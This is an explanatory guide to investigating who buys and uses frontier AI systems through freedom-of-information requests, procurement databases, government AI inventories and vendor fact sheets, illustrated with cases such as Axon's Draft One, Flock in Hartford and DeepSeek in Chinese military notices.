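# Investigating Secretive AI Developers Through Their Customers, Procurement Data and Public Records

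## What outsiders can learn about an AI company, and from whom

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are known as frontier developers. They decide most of what the public learns about their customers, contracts and how their systems behave in use. Journalists, researchers and civil society groups who want to know more need sources outside the companies. Many of the organisations that buy or regulate the technology are public bodies that must by law disclose information, and almost any sale or piece of software leaves traces in purchase entries, invoices, network traffic and users' memories.

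Most such investigations concern a deployment, meaning one organisation's use of an AI system for a particular purpose. If a police force drafts reports with a chatbot and a tax office answers letters with the same chatbot, those are two deployments. How much an outsider can find out about either depends largely on who holds the documents and whether the law requires the holder to release them.

### Whom freedom-of-information law binds

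The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 gives "any person" a right to the records of federal agencies. The requester may be a foreigner or a corporation and generally need not give a reason, according to *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Sheffner, 2020), a legal overview written for Congress. The agency must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies. An exemption is a legal ground for withholding all or part of a document.

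The Freedom of Information Act applies to executive branch agencies. The Census Bureau's *FOIA Request Process FAQs* state that it does not cover records held by private businesses, so a frontier developer can ignore a request made under it. Receiving federal money does not by itself bring a company under the Act. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover a private recipient of federal grants because no agency closely supervised its work from day to day.

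Every US state and the District of Columbia has its own open-records law, which covers local bodies such as police departments and city halls, according to FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics*. Subject to exemptions, outsiders can therefore request permit applications and letters from the files of a town that hosts a developer's data centre, even though they cannot request the company's own copies. Federal regulators are useful for the same reason. FOIA does not cover private organisations, but the Digital Media Law Project's *What Records Are Available Under FOIA* notes that it may cover records they file with a federal agency.

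What a requester can get then depends largely on what counts as an "agency record". Under the Supreme Court's test, which Sheffner sets out, the agency must have created or obtained the material and must control it when the request arrives. A document written by the developer, such as a price quote or security questionnaire, can therefore become an agency record once it is in the agency's files. But *Forsham* limits the Act to records an agency did obtain, not those "which merely could have been obtained". If an agency had a contractual right to see a model's test results but never used it, the requester cannot get them under the Act, and the agency has no duty to create a document in their place.

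*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman of open-records requests to 42 US agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic information about the AI systems they were running, such as what data had been used to train them.

It is less clear whether the public can obtain records that a vendor stores for a public body, and the answer can depend on the county and the filing date. In Washington State, people asked cities for images from licence-plate cameras run by Flock Safety, which stores the images on its own systems. A Skagit County court ruled in November 2025 that the images "are public records" because the cities had paid for them and benefited from them, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The Daily Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage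 is public record* reports that a Snohomish County judge agreed, but a Pierce County judge ruled the opposite. The state then passed a law exempting such data, though not for requests already filed, according to Stop Flock's *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*.

Stanley and Yu (2026) argue in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, that government agencies have long outsourced work to private companies to keep it out of public view. They cite the New Orleans police, who avoided local rules by relying on a private organisation for face recognition.

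### Five kinds of evidence

Public records are documents a public body holds, such as emails, contracts, policies and logs. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) reports that two newsrooms asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. In one log, an assistant to the mayor of Bellingham asked the chatbot for a letter supporting a grant application, and about half the sentences in the letter the mayor sent matched the output fully or in part. These records are good evidence because people wrote them for their own purposes before any reporter asked. But they are only as complete as the public body's record-keeping. The mayor's own chats were missing because she had not logged in, and the chatbot had not saved them.

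Procurement data comes from the records of public purchases, which include every document from the first notice to the last invoice. Governments publish much of this data, and commercial sites copy it. For instance, Govly's *Orange County M00000119825* lists a Florida county's purchase of 1,000 seats of ChatGPT Enterprise for $181,313, covering one year from January 2026. Such entries are quick to search and give exact amounts and dates, but they don't show how anyone used the software.

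Interviews can reveal information that no file contains. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), which draws on 23 hours of interviews with staff in seven cities, found that cities were getting AI through purchasing cards, free accounts, donations and contracts borrowed from other governments. One IT leader said it was hard to learn about small purchases before departments had made them. But people misremember and have reasons to flatter or blame, so it is safest to check an interview against a document or a second witness.

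Leaked files come from insiders or hackers and can expose internal papers that a records request to the company would not reach. The face-recognition firm Clearview AI lost its customer list this way. Stanley and Yu recall documents that the hacking group Anonymous obtained in 2011, which described plans for a covert sabotage campaign against critics and unions. The plans had circulated among companies including Palantir and Bank of America. Even a genuine document like this proves only that a plan existed, so investigators need separate evidence that the file is authentic and that someone carried out the plan.

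Anyone with a copy of the product can inspect it for evidence. An app teardown, which examines a program's files, code and network traffic, can reveal what the program does and whose services it calls. It usually can't trace activity beyond the first server the program contacts. Some products are also hard to obtain. Stanley and Yu report that Flock has been able to keep the security research company IPVM from testing its cameras because it controls them through the cloud after sale.

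### Five levels of claim

A contract shows that a city bought a system, but the city may not use it. Claims about a system can be made at five levels, depending on what the evidence shows. "Offered" means a seller proposed the system, and "bought" means the organisation committed to buying it. "Available to staff" means particular employees could open it, and "used" means at least one of them ran it for work. "Used with an effect" means its output made a difference to someone.

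Harlow Ferry is an invented town, and NoteClerk is an invented report-writing assistant for police. In January, a NoteClerk salesperson emails the town's police chief a quote and an invitation to a demonstration. The email proves only that the company offered NoteClerk. Real investigations turn up similar documents. 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like* relies on emails in which Axon, a large police supplier, invited departments to webinars about Draft One, a tool that writes draft reports from body-camera audio. An invitation does not show that a department accepted.

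In March Harlow Ferry signs a purchase order for forty licences. The signed order proves the purchase, and a paid invoice is stronger proof because orders sometimes fall through. In May an administrator assigns accounts. The list of assigned licences would show this, as would a message telling named officers that their accounts are live. A policy that permits NoteClerk would not, because a department can write the policy months before anyone can log in. The Orange County entry also falls short of this level, because it records a thousand seats but doesn't show that anyone was assigned one.

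Showing that a product is actually used requires a usage log. For NoteClerk, the log might show that, say, one officer generated sixty drafts in June for real incidents rather than in training. Draft One offers something close to this, since an Axon product card advertises user-level reports on how many drafts officers generated and how many reports they submitted or copied.

Proving an effect is much harder. In Harlow Ferry, it would take the AI draft, the officer's final report and a prosecutor's charging memo that relies on a sentence from the draft. A count of drafts is not enough. EFF concluded that there is "no meaningful way to audit Draft One usage", for a police chief or for an independent researcher. That seems too strong if an audit means counting drafts, given what the product card promises. But proving an effect requires tracing AI-written text into a particular report, and being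 unable to audit that is a serious obstacle.

Public records can show that a city employee used an AI tool without establishing that the tool affected a decision. KPUG's *New details emerge following City of Bellingham’s use of AI* reports that, according to public records, a city employee allegedly had a chatbot draft bidding requirements that would favour one company over another. The favoured company's bid was $1 million higher than the runner-up's. The chat log is good evidence that the employee used the chatbot, and the award is on record, but the claim that the chatbot's wording decided the award remains an allegation. The mayor called the allegation serious but said there appeared to be more context than the records contained.

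The levels also do not always appear in order. Sanford found that the city of Everett paid for ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees while other staff used the free version. The logs came from nearly every department, but anyone who had searched only for a contract would have found very little and might have concluded that the city hardly used ChatGPT.

### From the developer to the user

Even good evidence of a purchase may not mention the company under investigation. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry as a network in which upstream organisations supply inputs, such as chips, computing power or models, that downstream ones depend on. For a police product, a developer might train a model, and a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon might host it and sell access. A product company would then build an application that sends text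 to the model and shows the answer to the officer under the product company's own brand. A reseller, a firm that sells another company's product, would take the order and the payment.

When a developer sells through a reseller, its name doesn't appear in the supplier field, the most searchable part of the purchase record. The Orange County entry lists Carahsoft Technology Corp as the supplier and mentions OpenAI only in the item description, so a search for OpenAI as the supplier would miss the sale. Selling through resellers is ordinary practice. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, lists products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on its *Buy SI* page, last updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.) For all four companies, the instruction to buyers is "Contact reseller".

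Product companies hide the developer more thoroughly, often without meaning to. Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024) states that Axon built Draft One with Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Axon (2026) publishes a list of sub-processors, the outside firms that handle its customers' data. The July edition names Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services for the company's evidence and records products. It does not mention OpenAI, although it names Google's Gemini for an emergency-call product. A reader with only the list might wrongly rule OpenAI out, since the "Azure" entry could include OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. The 2024 page is evidence only of how Axon built the tool then, and a product company can change models without renaming the product.

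Sometimes an agency uses AI without a separate purchase that investigators could find. GSA reminds agencies that they might already have AI through existing tools or cloud platforms. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Anthropic's Claude reached US military officials through Amazon's cloud and Palantir's software.

Asking the product company may not help either. Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 fact sheets that vendors completed for local governments, and 22 received the lowest mark for disclosure about training data. Some vendors were guarding trade secrets, and one worried that "everything's FOIAed" and might end up with a competitor. But vendors who had built on another company's model often could not answer because the developer had never told them. One suggestion from the interviews was to add standard options for common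 models to the fact sheet, since "everyone is using GPT".

A map of the industry can help investigators find possible links between developers and product companies. Cen and colleagues extracted links between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news stories, press releases and company blogs. They started their searches from 36 model providers, so coverage is densest around the large developers. They warn that public documents omit private deals, so a developer and a product company may be linked even if the data shows no connection.

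### The order of work

Investigations go best when they start from a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. "Harlow Ferry uses AI" is too vague to test, but "Harlow Ferry officers used NoteClerk to draft arrest reports in June" specifies a level, an organisation, a product and a period.

The next step is to identify the record that would prove the claim, here the usage report for June, and then to work out who holds it. If the police department's administrator can export the report, the department is the place to ask. If only the vendor can, the success of a request may depend on how the state's courts treat vendor-held data. If the claim also names the developer, proving it takes another record, perhaps a sub-processor list or a security review, which someone else probably holds, such as the town's IT office. In some of the cities in the procurement study, tools bought on a purchasing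 card never passed through the procurement department, so the evidence may be a card statement in the files of the department that paid.

Sometimes only a private company has a record, or no one kept it. The investigator then has to rely on leaks, examine the product or talk to people. The records request produced no log of the Bellingham mayor's chats, but she told Sanford in an interview that she had used both ChatGPT and Claude in her job.

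## Finding the buyers in procurement data and official AI registers

Governments publish many details of their purchases, so it makes sense to search before sending a records request. A search is free and doesn't alert the buyer or the seller. It can also turn up a contract number and the name of the purchasing office, and quoting both makes a request harder to misread.

### Where to search

Two websites cover most US federal contracting. Agencies post notices on SAM.gov when they want a supplier, and sometimes post justifications for buying from one company without competition. USAspending.gov lists the awards, with amounts and later changes. Both are worth checking, because a notice may describe the work over many pages while the award entry has only a phrase such as "software licences". Defense Department awards appear about 90 days late, so an investigator who finds no recent military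 purchase should search again three months later.

TED (Tenders Electronic Daily) is the European Union's site for larger public contracts. Buyers usually write their notices in their own language, so product names work better as search terms than descriptions do. The UK's equivalent is Find a Tender. Since the Procurement Act 2023 took effect in February 2025, UK buyers have had to post notices there at more stages of a contract, including when they change or end it. Smaller purchases may appear only on national or local sites, or not be published at all.

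These sites are not much use for finding what American cities and counties buy with their own money. Orange County's ChatGPT licences appear instead on a commercial site that copies local purchase data. Council agendas may also reveal purchases that no database contains, in cities that must put legislation before the council for every procurement contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* found that some cities had this rule and others did not.

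### Which names to search

An investigator looking for Anthropic's customers might begin by searching for "Anthropic" and "Claude", the name of its models. But GSA directs federal buyers to resellers, so the investigator would search for resellers' names next. Carahsoft, which supplied Orange County, sells software from many companies, so its name is useful mainly in combination with a product name. The last names to search for are those of integrators, companies that build other firms' technology into a larger system for a customer. Claude reached US military officials through Palantir's software and Amazon's cloud, and a purchase entry for either might not contain the word "Claude". Such an entry is only a lead until the investigator finds a document that names the model.

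Searching by company also brings up false matches. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* cites a US government watchdog that in 2022 found over 20 federal contracts, worth more than $7 million in total, with companies that either specialised in face recognition or had awards related to it. A company that specialises in face recognition can sell an agency something else, so investigators need to check each contract before calling it a face-recognition purchase.

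It helps to write down every search term, site and date. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a search found nothing because the agency has no contract or because the investigator forgot to search for the reseller.

### How to read an entry

Suppose a federal park police force buys NoteClerk, the invented report-writing assistant, through a reseller. The entry lists the force as the buyer and the reseller as the recipient. It gives a term of one year, with four more years at the force's option, and a potential value of $2 million. This is the contract ceiling, the most the force may spend if it takes up every option. The obligated amount, the money the force has legally committed, is $140,000. Eight months later, an amendment adds $60,000 for more licences, bringing the commitment to $200,000. A headline about a "$2 million AI contract" would overstate that commitment tenfold, and the force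 may have paid less than $200,000 so far.

Amendments show what the buyer did after the announcement. If the force takes up its second-year option, it presumably saw a reason to keep the product. A negative amount means the force withdrew money it had committed, perhaps because it dropped licences. The start date usually marks the beginning of the contract term, but officers may get their accounts weeks later or never.

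The Orange County entry lists $181,313 for 1,000 seats, or about $15 per seat per month, which an investigator could compare with what other public customers pay. Of the five levels of claim, it supports "bought". A careful investigator would still ask the county for the purchase order, because the entry is a copy on a commercial site.

### What purchase data leave out

Public bodies get a lot of AI without signing a new contract. A free trial creates no payment to record. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* includes a city official's account of a generative AI pilot that cost $5. The study also notes that Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive-policing software as a "philanthropic gift". One city required a contract and a written scope of work even for a donated tool, but in others employees could start using free or cheap tools without notifying anyone.

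A city can sometimes buy through another government's contract without running its own competition. The detailed requirements, rival bids and scoring may then be held by the government that ran the original purchase, so an investigator has to find out which government that was.

Models bought through cloud accounts are hard to spot. An agency with an existing cloud contract can start using a model that the provider hosts and pay for it through the usual bill. The contract may be older than the model, and its description will not mention the model. Subcontracts are also hard to follow. USAspending includes some, but it depends on the main contractors to report them and rarely covers suppliers further down the chain. It deliberately leaves out classified contracts.

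US agencies can also use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the ordinary rules for federal contracts. Congress created them to attract companies that avoid government work, and the military uses them heavily for prototypes, including the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with frontier developers. They do not always appear with ordinary contracts in procurement data, and some go through a consortium whose manager is the named recipient. An investigator who searches only for contract awards to a developer can miss an agreement worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

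An empty search is therefore weak evidence that an agency doesn't use a product. It is stronger evidence that the agency didn't buy the product directly from the developer under an ordinary contract.

### DeepSeek in Chinese military notices

Purchase notices matter most when outsiders cannot question the buyer. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, posts many of its notices on a public procurement platform. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents there over six months that explicitly called for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. Cheung and Lau acknowledge that military AI notices are a small share of the total, but consider the focus on DeepSeek significant. Their count also covers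 only what the military chose to publish. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all the tenders behind the study.

DeepSeek is not among the winning suppliers that the study highlights. A table in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (2025), the journal that published the study, names five private companies. Shenzhen Xunfang Technology, for example, won a contract for an "integrated AI training and inference server", and Hubei Zhongke Network Technology won one for a "large language model server". DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, so a supplier can download a model and sell a server with it installed. None of the five project names in the table mentions DeepSeek either, so a search for "DeepSeek" in only supplier names and project titles would have missed all five projects.

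A request for bids shows only that the buyer wanted something. This is less than "offered", the lowest of the five levels, because no seller has proposed anything yet. An award notice supports "bought". Cheung and Lau had to look beyond the notices for evidence of use. They cite the head of a science committee at a state aircraft design institute, who said his team was using DeepSeek for research. They also describe police pilot projects, but report that police mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks, and they call adoption "nascent".

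Other researchers differ in how much they infer from similar notices. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and treated them as evidence of the military's "priorities and ambitions". The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* goes further, concluding from three years of procurement documents that the military is "actively adopting" commercial language models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. But the documents it describes are requests for proposals, which can't establish that anyone installed or used a model.

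In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint investigation that brought the evidence up to date. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency report, describes five of the notices the committees examined:

| Date of notice | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models to run on a military office network and adapt for local use |
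| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers to support development work for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Models for building software and AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Local help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

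The details of the notices are more informative than their number. The May notice was a request for comments, an early step when the military might still change or drop the project. It also required the models to work entirely on an internal network, so DeepSeek would receive no traffic showing how the military used them. The July notice for the cyber range is the most alarming of the five, but it describes a training environment. According to IANS, the committees cited no real operation involving DeepSeek.

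The same investigation found companies that used Chinese models without buying them. Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US-based infrastructure for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so even an investigator with all their contracts would have found no sale by a developer. The committees learned of the use through document requests and briefings, but a journalist has far less leverage over a company than a congressional committee does.

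The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns in the joint report that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees' chairmen want a standard that would let buyers identify the underlying model. If suppliers complied, the standard would help investigators as much as buyers, because the model's name could appear in the purchase file.

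### What agencies say they use

An AI use-case inventory is a government body's published list of the AI systems it uses. It can include tools that an agency built itself, received for free or got through another agency, which may not appear in purchase data. US federal agencies publish inventories under a 2020 executive order, a later act of Congress and a 2025 White House memorandum. The combined 2024 inventory contained over 2,000 uses. The news site Nextgov/FCW counted over 3,000 for 2025, as cited in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026). Some of that increase may reflect better reporting rather than more use of AI.

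The requirement exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses. Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that these are often the areas of greatest outside interest. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate inventories even among agencies that must report. A missing entry therefore proves very little, but an entry is useful evidence because an agency has little reason to invent a system. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest looking for AI-written text in government publications as a partial check on these disclosures.

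An entry can also be too vague to identify a developer. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, describes an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory in which a vendor sorts incoming tips using "commercially available large language models", a phrase that could fit any frontier developer.

### Mobile Fortify

The same inventory helped to settle a question about Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. The public learned of the app on 26 June 2025 from 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, which drew on leaked internal emails from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). One email had gone to everyone in ICE's enforcement and removal branch, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The email told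 officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". This is good evidence that ICE had made the app available to staff, but it does not prove that anyone used it.

The leak did not identify the supplier of the app's face-recognition technology, but Homeland Security's 2025 inventory later named NEC, a Japanese company. According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, this answered a question that had been open since the first reports. NEC had been a reasonable guess because it had already provided face-matching algorithms for the department's main biometric database. AFSC, a Quaker organisation that researches companies involved in immigration enforcement, also describes NEC as one of three main suppliers of biometric technology in the US, but NEC's history could not rule out the other two.

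The ICE entry, which DHS AI Explorer's *US Department of Homeland Security* reproduces, gives 20 May 2025 as the app's operational date, five weeks before the leak became public. It also states that NEC is a vendor to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and that ICE "does not contract directly with NEC". CBP owns and runs the matching models, and the app displays the results to ICE officers. Someone who searched for payments from ICE to NEC would therefore have found none for this app and might have wrongly cleared the company. The entry refers readers to CBP's own entry for details of the models, so an investigator needs to read both.

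An operational date supports the claim that a tool was available to staff, but not that they used it. For evidence of use, Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) relied on other federal records. It reported that agents across the country were using the app, including while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters.

The leak revealed the app's existence months before the inventory did, and the inventory identified the supplier, whose name might otherwise have remained a guess. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project also lists a Homeland Security privacy analysis of Mobile Fortify dated 1 February 2025, almost five months before the leak. Officials may write privacy analyses before a system goes into use, so these documents are worth requesting by name when a federal system handles personal data.

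### What vendors disclose on fact sheets

Some local governments ask vendors to describe their AI systems on a standard form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of over 600 public bodies, publishes a form with 23 open-ended questions and keeps a searchable registry of the answers. The registry gives investigators a rare collection of vendors' own explanations of their products to public buyers.

Kuehnert and colleagues tested how much these forms reveal. They collected 39 completed fact sheets, some not public, and two researchers independently scored the answers from one to three using a published transparency rubric. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

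Vendors were most open about what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 sheets got the top score for describing the intended use and its limits, with clear accounts of tools for handling permits or detecting urban blight. Vendors disclosed far less about how they had built and tested their products. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score for training data, including one in which the vendor wrote only that its dataset was "collected with proprietary methods". In ten more, vendors named the type of data but rarely explained how they had obtained it or whom it represented.

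Reporting on performance was no better. Twenty-one sheets reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Other vendors gave a score, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but did not describe the test behind it. None used a publicly available dataset, so an outsider could not repeat the test. One vendor answered the performance question with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

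The vendors' motives help explain these answers. Several treated the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. The coalition mainly checks whether answers are complete, not whether they are true. The researchers measured how much vendors disclosed and did not test the products, so even a sheet with top marks could contain false claims.

A fact sheet is therefore good evidence that a vendor offered a product for a particular purpose, but weak evidence of how well the product works. It can still help an investigator decide what to ask for next. Some officials asked vendors further questions after getting vague answers, and the replies may be in the agency's email. If a sheet claims 90% accuracy, an investigator can ask the agency for any test report it received and for its correspondence with the vendor about that figure.

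## Writing and sending public records requests

A records officer has to turn each request into a search, often of several systems that the requester has never seen. Requests tend to fail when the officer cannot tell where to look or when a literal reading excludes documents the requester wanted, so good drafting mostly means preventing these two problems.

### What to ask for

A request should name the product, its maker and any reseller, because an agency may have filed its records under any of the three. It should also name the kinds of record sought. In 2025 EFF published the wording it had tried in requests to police departments that used Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool. The table below adapts that wording for AI products in general and adds the highest level of claim that each kind of record usually supports.

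| Record | Wording that helps | Usually supports |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and agreements | Include amendments, free trials and informal arrangements | Bought |
| Invoices | Ask for proof of payment too | Bought |
| Emails with the vendor | Give search terms, the vendor's email addresses and a short date range | Offered, sometimes used |
| Manuals and training slides | Ask for the version in use | Little alone, but they show which logs exist |
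| Settings | Say that a screenshot is enough | Available to staff, if accounts exist |
| Usage logs | Name the report and the menu that exports it | Used |
| Evaluations | Ask for the final report on any trial | Used, occasionally with an effect |

Emails can be among the most expensive records to request. Some agencies can search their email for a phrase and others only for an address, so EFF supplied both a phrase and an address. Axon also sends its customers many automated messages, and an agency may quote a large fee for hundreds of them unless the requester specifies a narrow date range.

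Requests for usage logs take the most preparation. EFF read Axon's manuals to learn which actions the software records, then wrote the menu steps into its requests so records officers could follow them. EFF understood that in some Axon products, an administrator had to look up officers one at a time. It had no names to give, so it asked for the first users who appeared when someone typed M, J or S into the search box. Those users might not have used Draft One, and Monroe County, New York, sent hundreds of pages of logs that never mentioned it.

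The right date range depends on the record. A contract may be several years old, but EFF suggests asking for only a few weeks of police reports because the cost rises quickly. Logs are worth requesting as a spreadsheet, which is much easier to sort and count than a PDF.

Federal agencies must waive or reduce fees under FOIA when releasing the records would contribute significantly to public understanding of government and is not mainly in the requester's commercial interest. States set their own fee rules, but a requester can ask for a waiver anywhere and should also ask for a fee estimate before the agency starts work.

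A request to the police in Harlow Ferry, the invented town whose officers use the invented NoteClerk, might read:

> I request these records about the report-writing software NoteClerk, including records that mention only its maker or reseller:
>
> 1. Every agreement that gives the department access to NoteClerk, including free trials and informal arrangements, with amendments and invoices.
> 2. The department's current NoteClerk settings. A screenshot is enough.
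> 3. The NoteClerk usage report for all users, 1 to 30 June 2026, as a spreadsheet. An administrator can export it from the Reports menu.
> 4. Emails between the department and NoteClerk's maker, 1 May to 30 June 2026, that contain the word "NoteClerk". You may leave out marketing newsletters.
>
> Please send each item as soon as it is ready. I am a journalist, I will publish what I learn, and I have no commercial interest in the records, so I ask you to waive any fees. If you cannot, please send me an estimate before you begin. If an item is unclear or too large, please call me and I will narrow it. If you find nothing for an item, please tell me which systems you searched.

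The last sentence makes it easier to judge a reply that no records were found. That reply is much stronger evidence if the agency searched its email and purchasing system than if it only checked a list of contracts.

### Broad and narrow requests

Asking an agency about all of its AI usually produces answers with little detail. Devon and Cornwall Police, in England, received a six-part questionnaire that named no product and ranged from contracts to the effect of AI on jobs. The force's published reply, *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* (Devon and Cornwall Police, 2026), names one tool, Redact Xpert, which finds personal data in documents, and describes its trial as over. But the force gave "still in trial phase" as its reason for having no contract details to report, and a similar reason for holding no evaluations. Those reasons are hard to reconcile with a finished trial if Redact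 Xpert was the only system.

The reply still provides leads. The force says it completes a data protection assessment before testing any AI application, and that an Emerging Technology Working Group considers proposals to adopt one. A second request could therefore ask for the Redact Xpert assessment and the group's papers on it. Both should exist if the force followed its own procedure.

A request can cover many kinds of record and still have a narrow subject. In November 2024, Koebler asked the Texas state police for seven groups of records on Massive Blue, an AI company that works with police (Koebler, 2024, *Massive Blue (Texas Department of Public Safety)*). The groups ranged from slide decks and insurance agreements to case reports, but all concerned that company, and the request listed its products by name. The department released some records with redactions, asked the state attorney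 general whether it could withhold others, and released more after the ruling. Its letters included a notice to a third party, presumably Massive Blue, so a vendor may learn of a request and object to it.

EFF warns that longer requests tend to take longer and cost more. It can make sense to request the settings and the manual first, since they are short, then use them to write a precise request for logs. But if an agency takes two months to answer each request, the logs will not arrive until the fifth month, and the agency may have deleted some of them by then.

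Sending the same request to many agencies means more fees and correspondence, but one agency often releases information that another withholds. EFF learned from an email released by police in Campbell, California, that San Francisco police were testing Draft One. Two other agencies sent AI-assisted police reports to EFF as email attachments, perhaps unintentionally. Identical wording also lets investigators count and compare replies. For a claim about one town, though, a single request tailored to the software that town uses will probably work better.

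### A false denial in Hartford

On 21 January 2026 a reporter for Inside Investigator asked the police in Hartford, Connecticut, for their most recent contract with Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras, gunshot detectors and drones. A week later the department replied that it had identified no such records and had no contract with Flock. But a Flock account executive had reportedly told another publication that the company had a drone contract with the city. The reporter sent the department that publication's article and asked whether it was wrong, but got no answer.

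In February she tried again, asking for all communications between the police and Flock since 1 December. This time the department released a $590,000 invoice addressed to the police chief, hundreds of automated alerts, and emails about basing drones on the roofs of three buildings.

The police explained that they had only a "no cost" memorandum of understanding to test Flock's gunshot detectors. They said that Flock had sent the invoice in error, that they had never paid the company, and that they had turned down the drones. Their first reply was false if such a memorandum counts as a contract. Either way, anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the police had no arrangement with Flock. EFF's wording on free trials and informal agreements would have covered the memorandum.

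The emails show an offer of drones and some detailed planning, but no purchase. The evidence on the gunshot detectors is much stronger. The police announced in November that they had decided to remove the test devices, but a Flock inventory from December lists 741 microphones, of which 208 were only planned and 32 had been removed, leaving 501 in place. In early January a sergeant and an investigator, who were evidently reading the detectors' reports, asked Flock about the devices after noticing that these reports competed with those from the city's existing system. A Flock employee wrote in late January that about 500 were deployed.

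The automated alerts covered at least 251 stolen vehicles and 199 car crashes. A requester who had excluded all automated emails to save money would not have received them, so the model request excludes only newsletters.

### The Draft One investigation

In spring 2025, EFF sent requests to dozens of police agencies that it believed were using Draft One. It asked for AI-assisted police reports, logs, settings, contracts, training materials, evaluations and emails with Axon. EFF called the results "mixed", and one software setting explained much of the difference between agencies.

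The police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require officers to disclose in their reports that they had used Draft One, and replied that they could not list the reports written with it because they "are not searchable." The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months. It required officers to end each report with a statement naming the tool, so a records manager could search for "Draft One." The police in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, also required the statement and found large numbers of reports.

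After finding the reports, EFF cut its request to ten because of the estimated price. The Palm Beach reports were an unusual sample because the office allowed Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge, and many of the reports concerned mental health or domestic disputes. EFF did not request the matching body-camera footage, partly because of cost and partly to protect the people in it, so nobody could check the reports for accuracy.

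Emails from Frederick, Colorado, cast doubt on the Lafayette answer. In August 2024, a Politico reporter asked the Frederick police for Draft One reports. An Axon representative first told the department that no filter existed, then wrote, "We track which reports use Draft One internally so I exported the data." Axon later gave the department code to extract the list itself. "Not searchable" may therefore mean that the police can't run the search themselves, although the vendor can produce the list in a few days. A requester who gets this reply can ask the agency to contact the vendor.

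#### The missing drafts

EFF's most important finding was that Draft One did not save the text it generated. Officers who used another company's records system pasted the text into their report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. Nobody could later tell which sentences the software had written. In a recorded discussion, an Axon product manager said that not saving drafts was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

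Another Axon executive argued that an officer using a word processor does not have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, the officer and Axon, unlike a report written in a word processor. EFF has the better argument, because if a report contains a false statement, it matters whether the officer made it up or failed to notice that the software had. Axon had not answered EFF's request for clarification when EFF published its findings in July 2025.

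Axon appears able to examine the drafts itself. Axon's *FAQ* (June 2025) describes an analysis that uses a language model to remove personal information, then compares the drafts with the reports officers submitted and summarizes the edits. An agency that took part might have such a summary, or at least a data-sharing agreement, and a requester could ask for both.

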